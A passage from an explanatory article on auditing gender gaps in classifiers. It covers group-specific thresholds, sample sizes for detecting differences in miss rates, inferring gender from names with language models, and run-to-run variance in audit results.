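A company can instead keep the classifier blind to gender and set a separate threshold for each gender, as Cheng and colleagues did with biographies. This can close a gap by making the system worse for everyone. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested group-specific thresholds on US census data, with groups defined by race and sex. Overall accuracy and the lowest group accuracy both fell by 13.3 points. Reweighting can also backfire, as it probably did for the anorexia detectors.

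### Auditing without storing everyone's gender

To measure a gap, a company needs to know the gender of only a sample of its users. It could ask volunteers for their gender and the correct label for one of their posts, run the detector on those posts, and count its correct and wrong answers for men and women. It could then delete the individual records and keep only the counts.

The sample need not be enormous. If the true miss rates are $m_w$ for women and $m_m$ for men, the number of true cases needed from each gender is about

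$$n=\frac{7.84\,[m_w(1-m_w)+m_m(1-m_m)]}{(m_m-m_w)^2}.$$

For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between miss rates of 30% and 40%, the company needs about 350 sad posts from each gender. If a fifth of posts are sad, that means about 1,800 volunteers of each gender. Detecting a five-point gap, with miss rates of 30% and 35%, requires nearly four times as many. Volunteers may also write differently from people who decline.

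*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies how an auditor can choose informative cases from a large pool instead of sampling at random. It measures differences in outcomes, so an audit of errors would also need correct labels.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* describes inferring gender as a way to estimate fairness when records are missing. This avoids asking people their gender, but the guesses can be inaccurate. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) had language models guess gender from 200 Chinese names in Latin script. With a basic prompt, one model answered for only 8% of the names and was right on 94% of those. When asked which gender was more commonly associated with each name, it answered for every name but was right on only 55%.

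If there are equal numbers of men and women and guesses of gender are right with probability $a$ regardless of what people write, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $2a-1$. At 55% accuracy, a ten-point gap is measured as one point. An auditor who knows $a$ can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by $2a-1$, but at 55% accuracy this also multiplies the random error by ten.

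For chatbots, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) tests whether a classifier can predict a library patron's sex from a language model's reply. Accuracy well above 50% means the replies differ systematically in wording. The paper uses this test as a first screen, because a difference in wording does not mean one group gets worse help.

An audit after a correction also needs a baseline for how much results vary between runs. When Tomar hid some or all of the demographic labels from the training methods, the audit's recommended method changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the data sample, altered the recommendation even more often, in 53.8% of comparisons. The gap on biographies likewise varied by about one point between runs of ordinary training. A company that retrains its model and finds the gap one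 point smaller should therefore check how much the gap changes when it repeats the original training.
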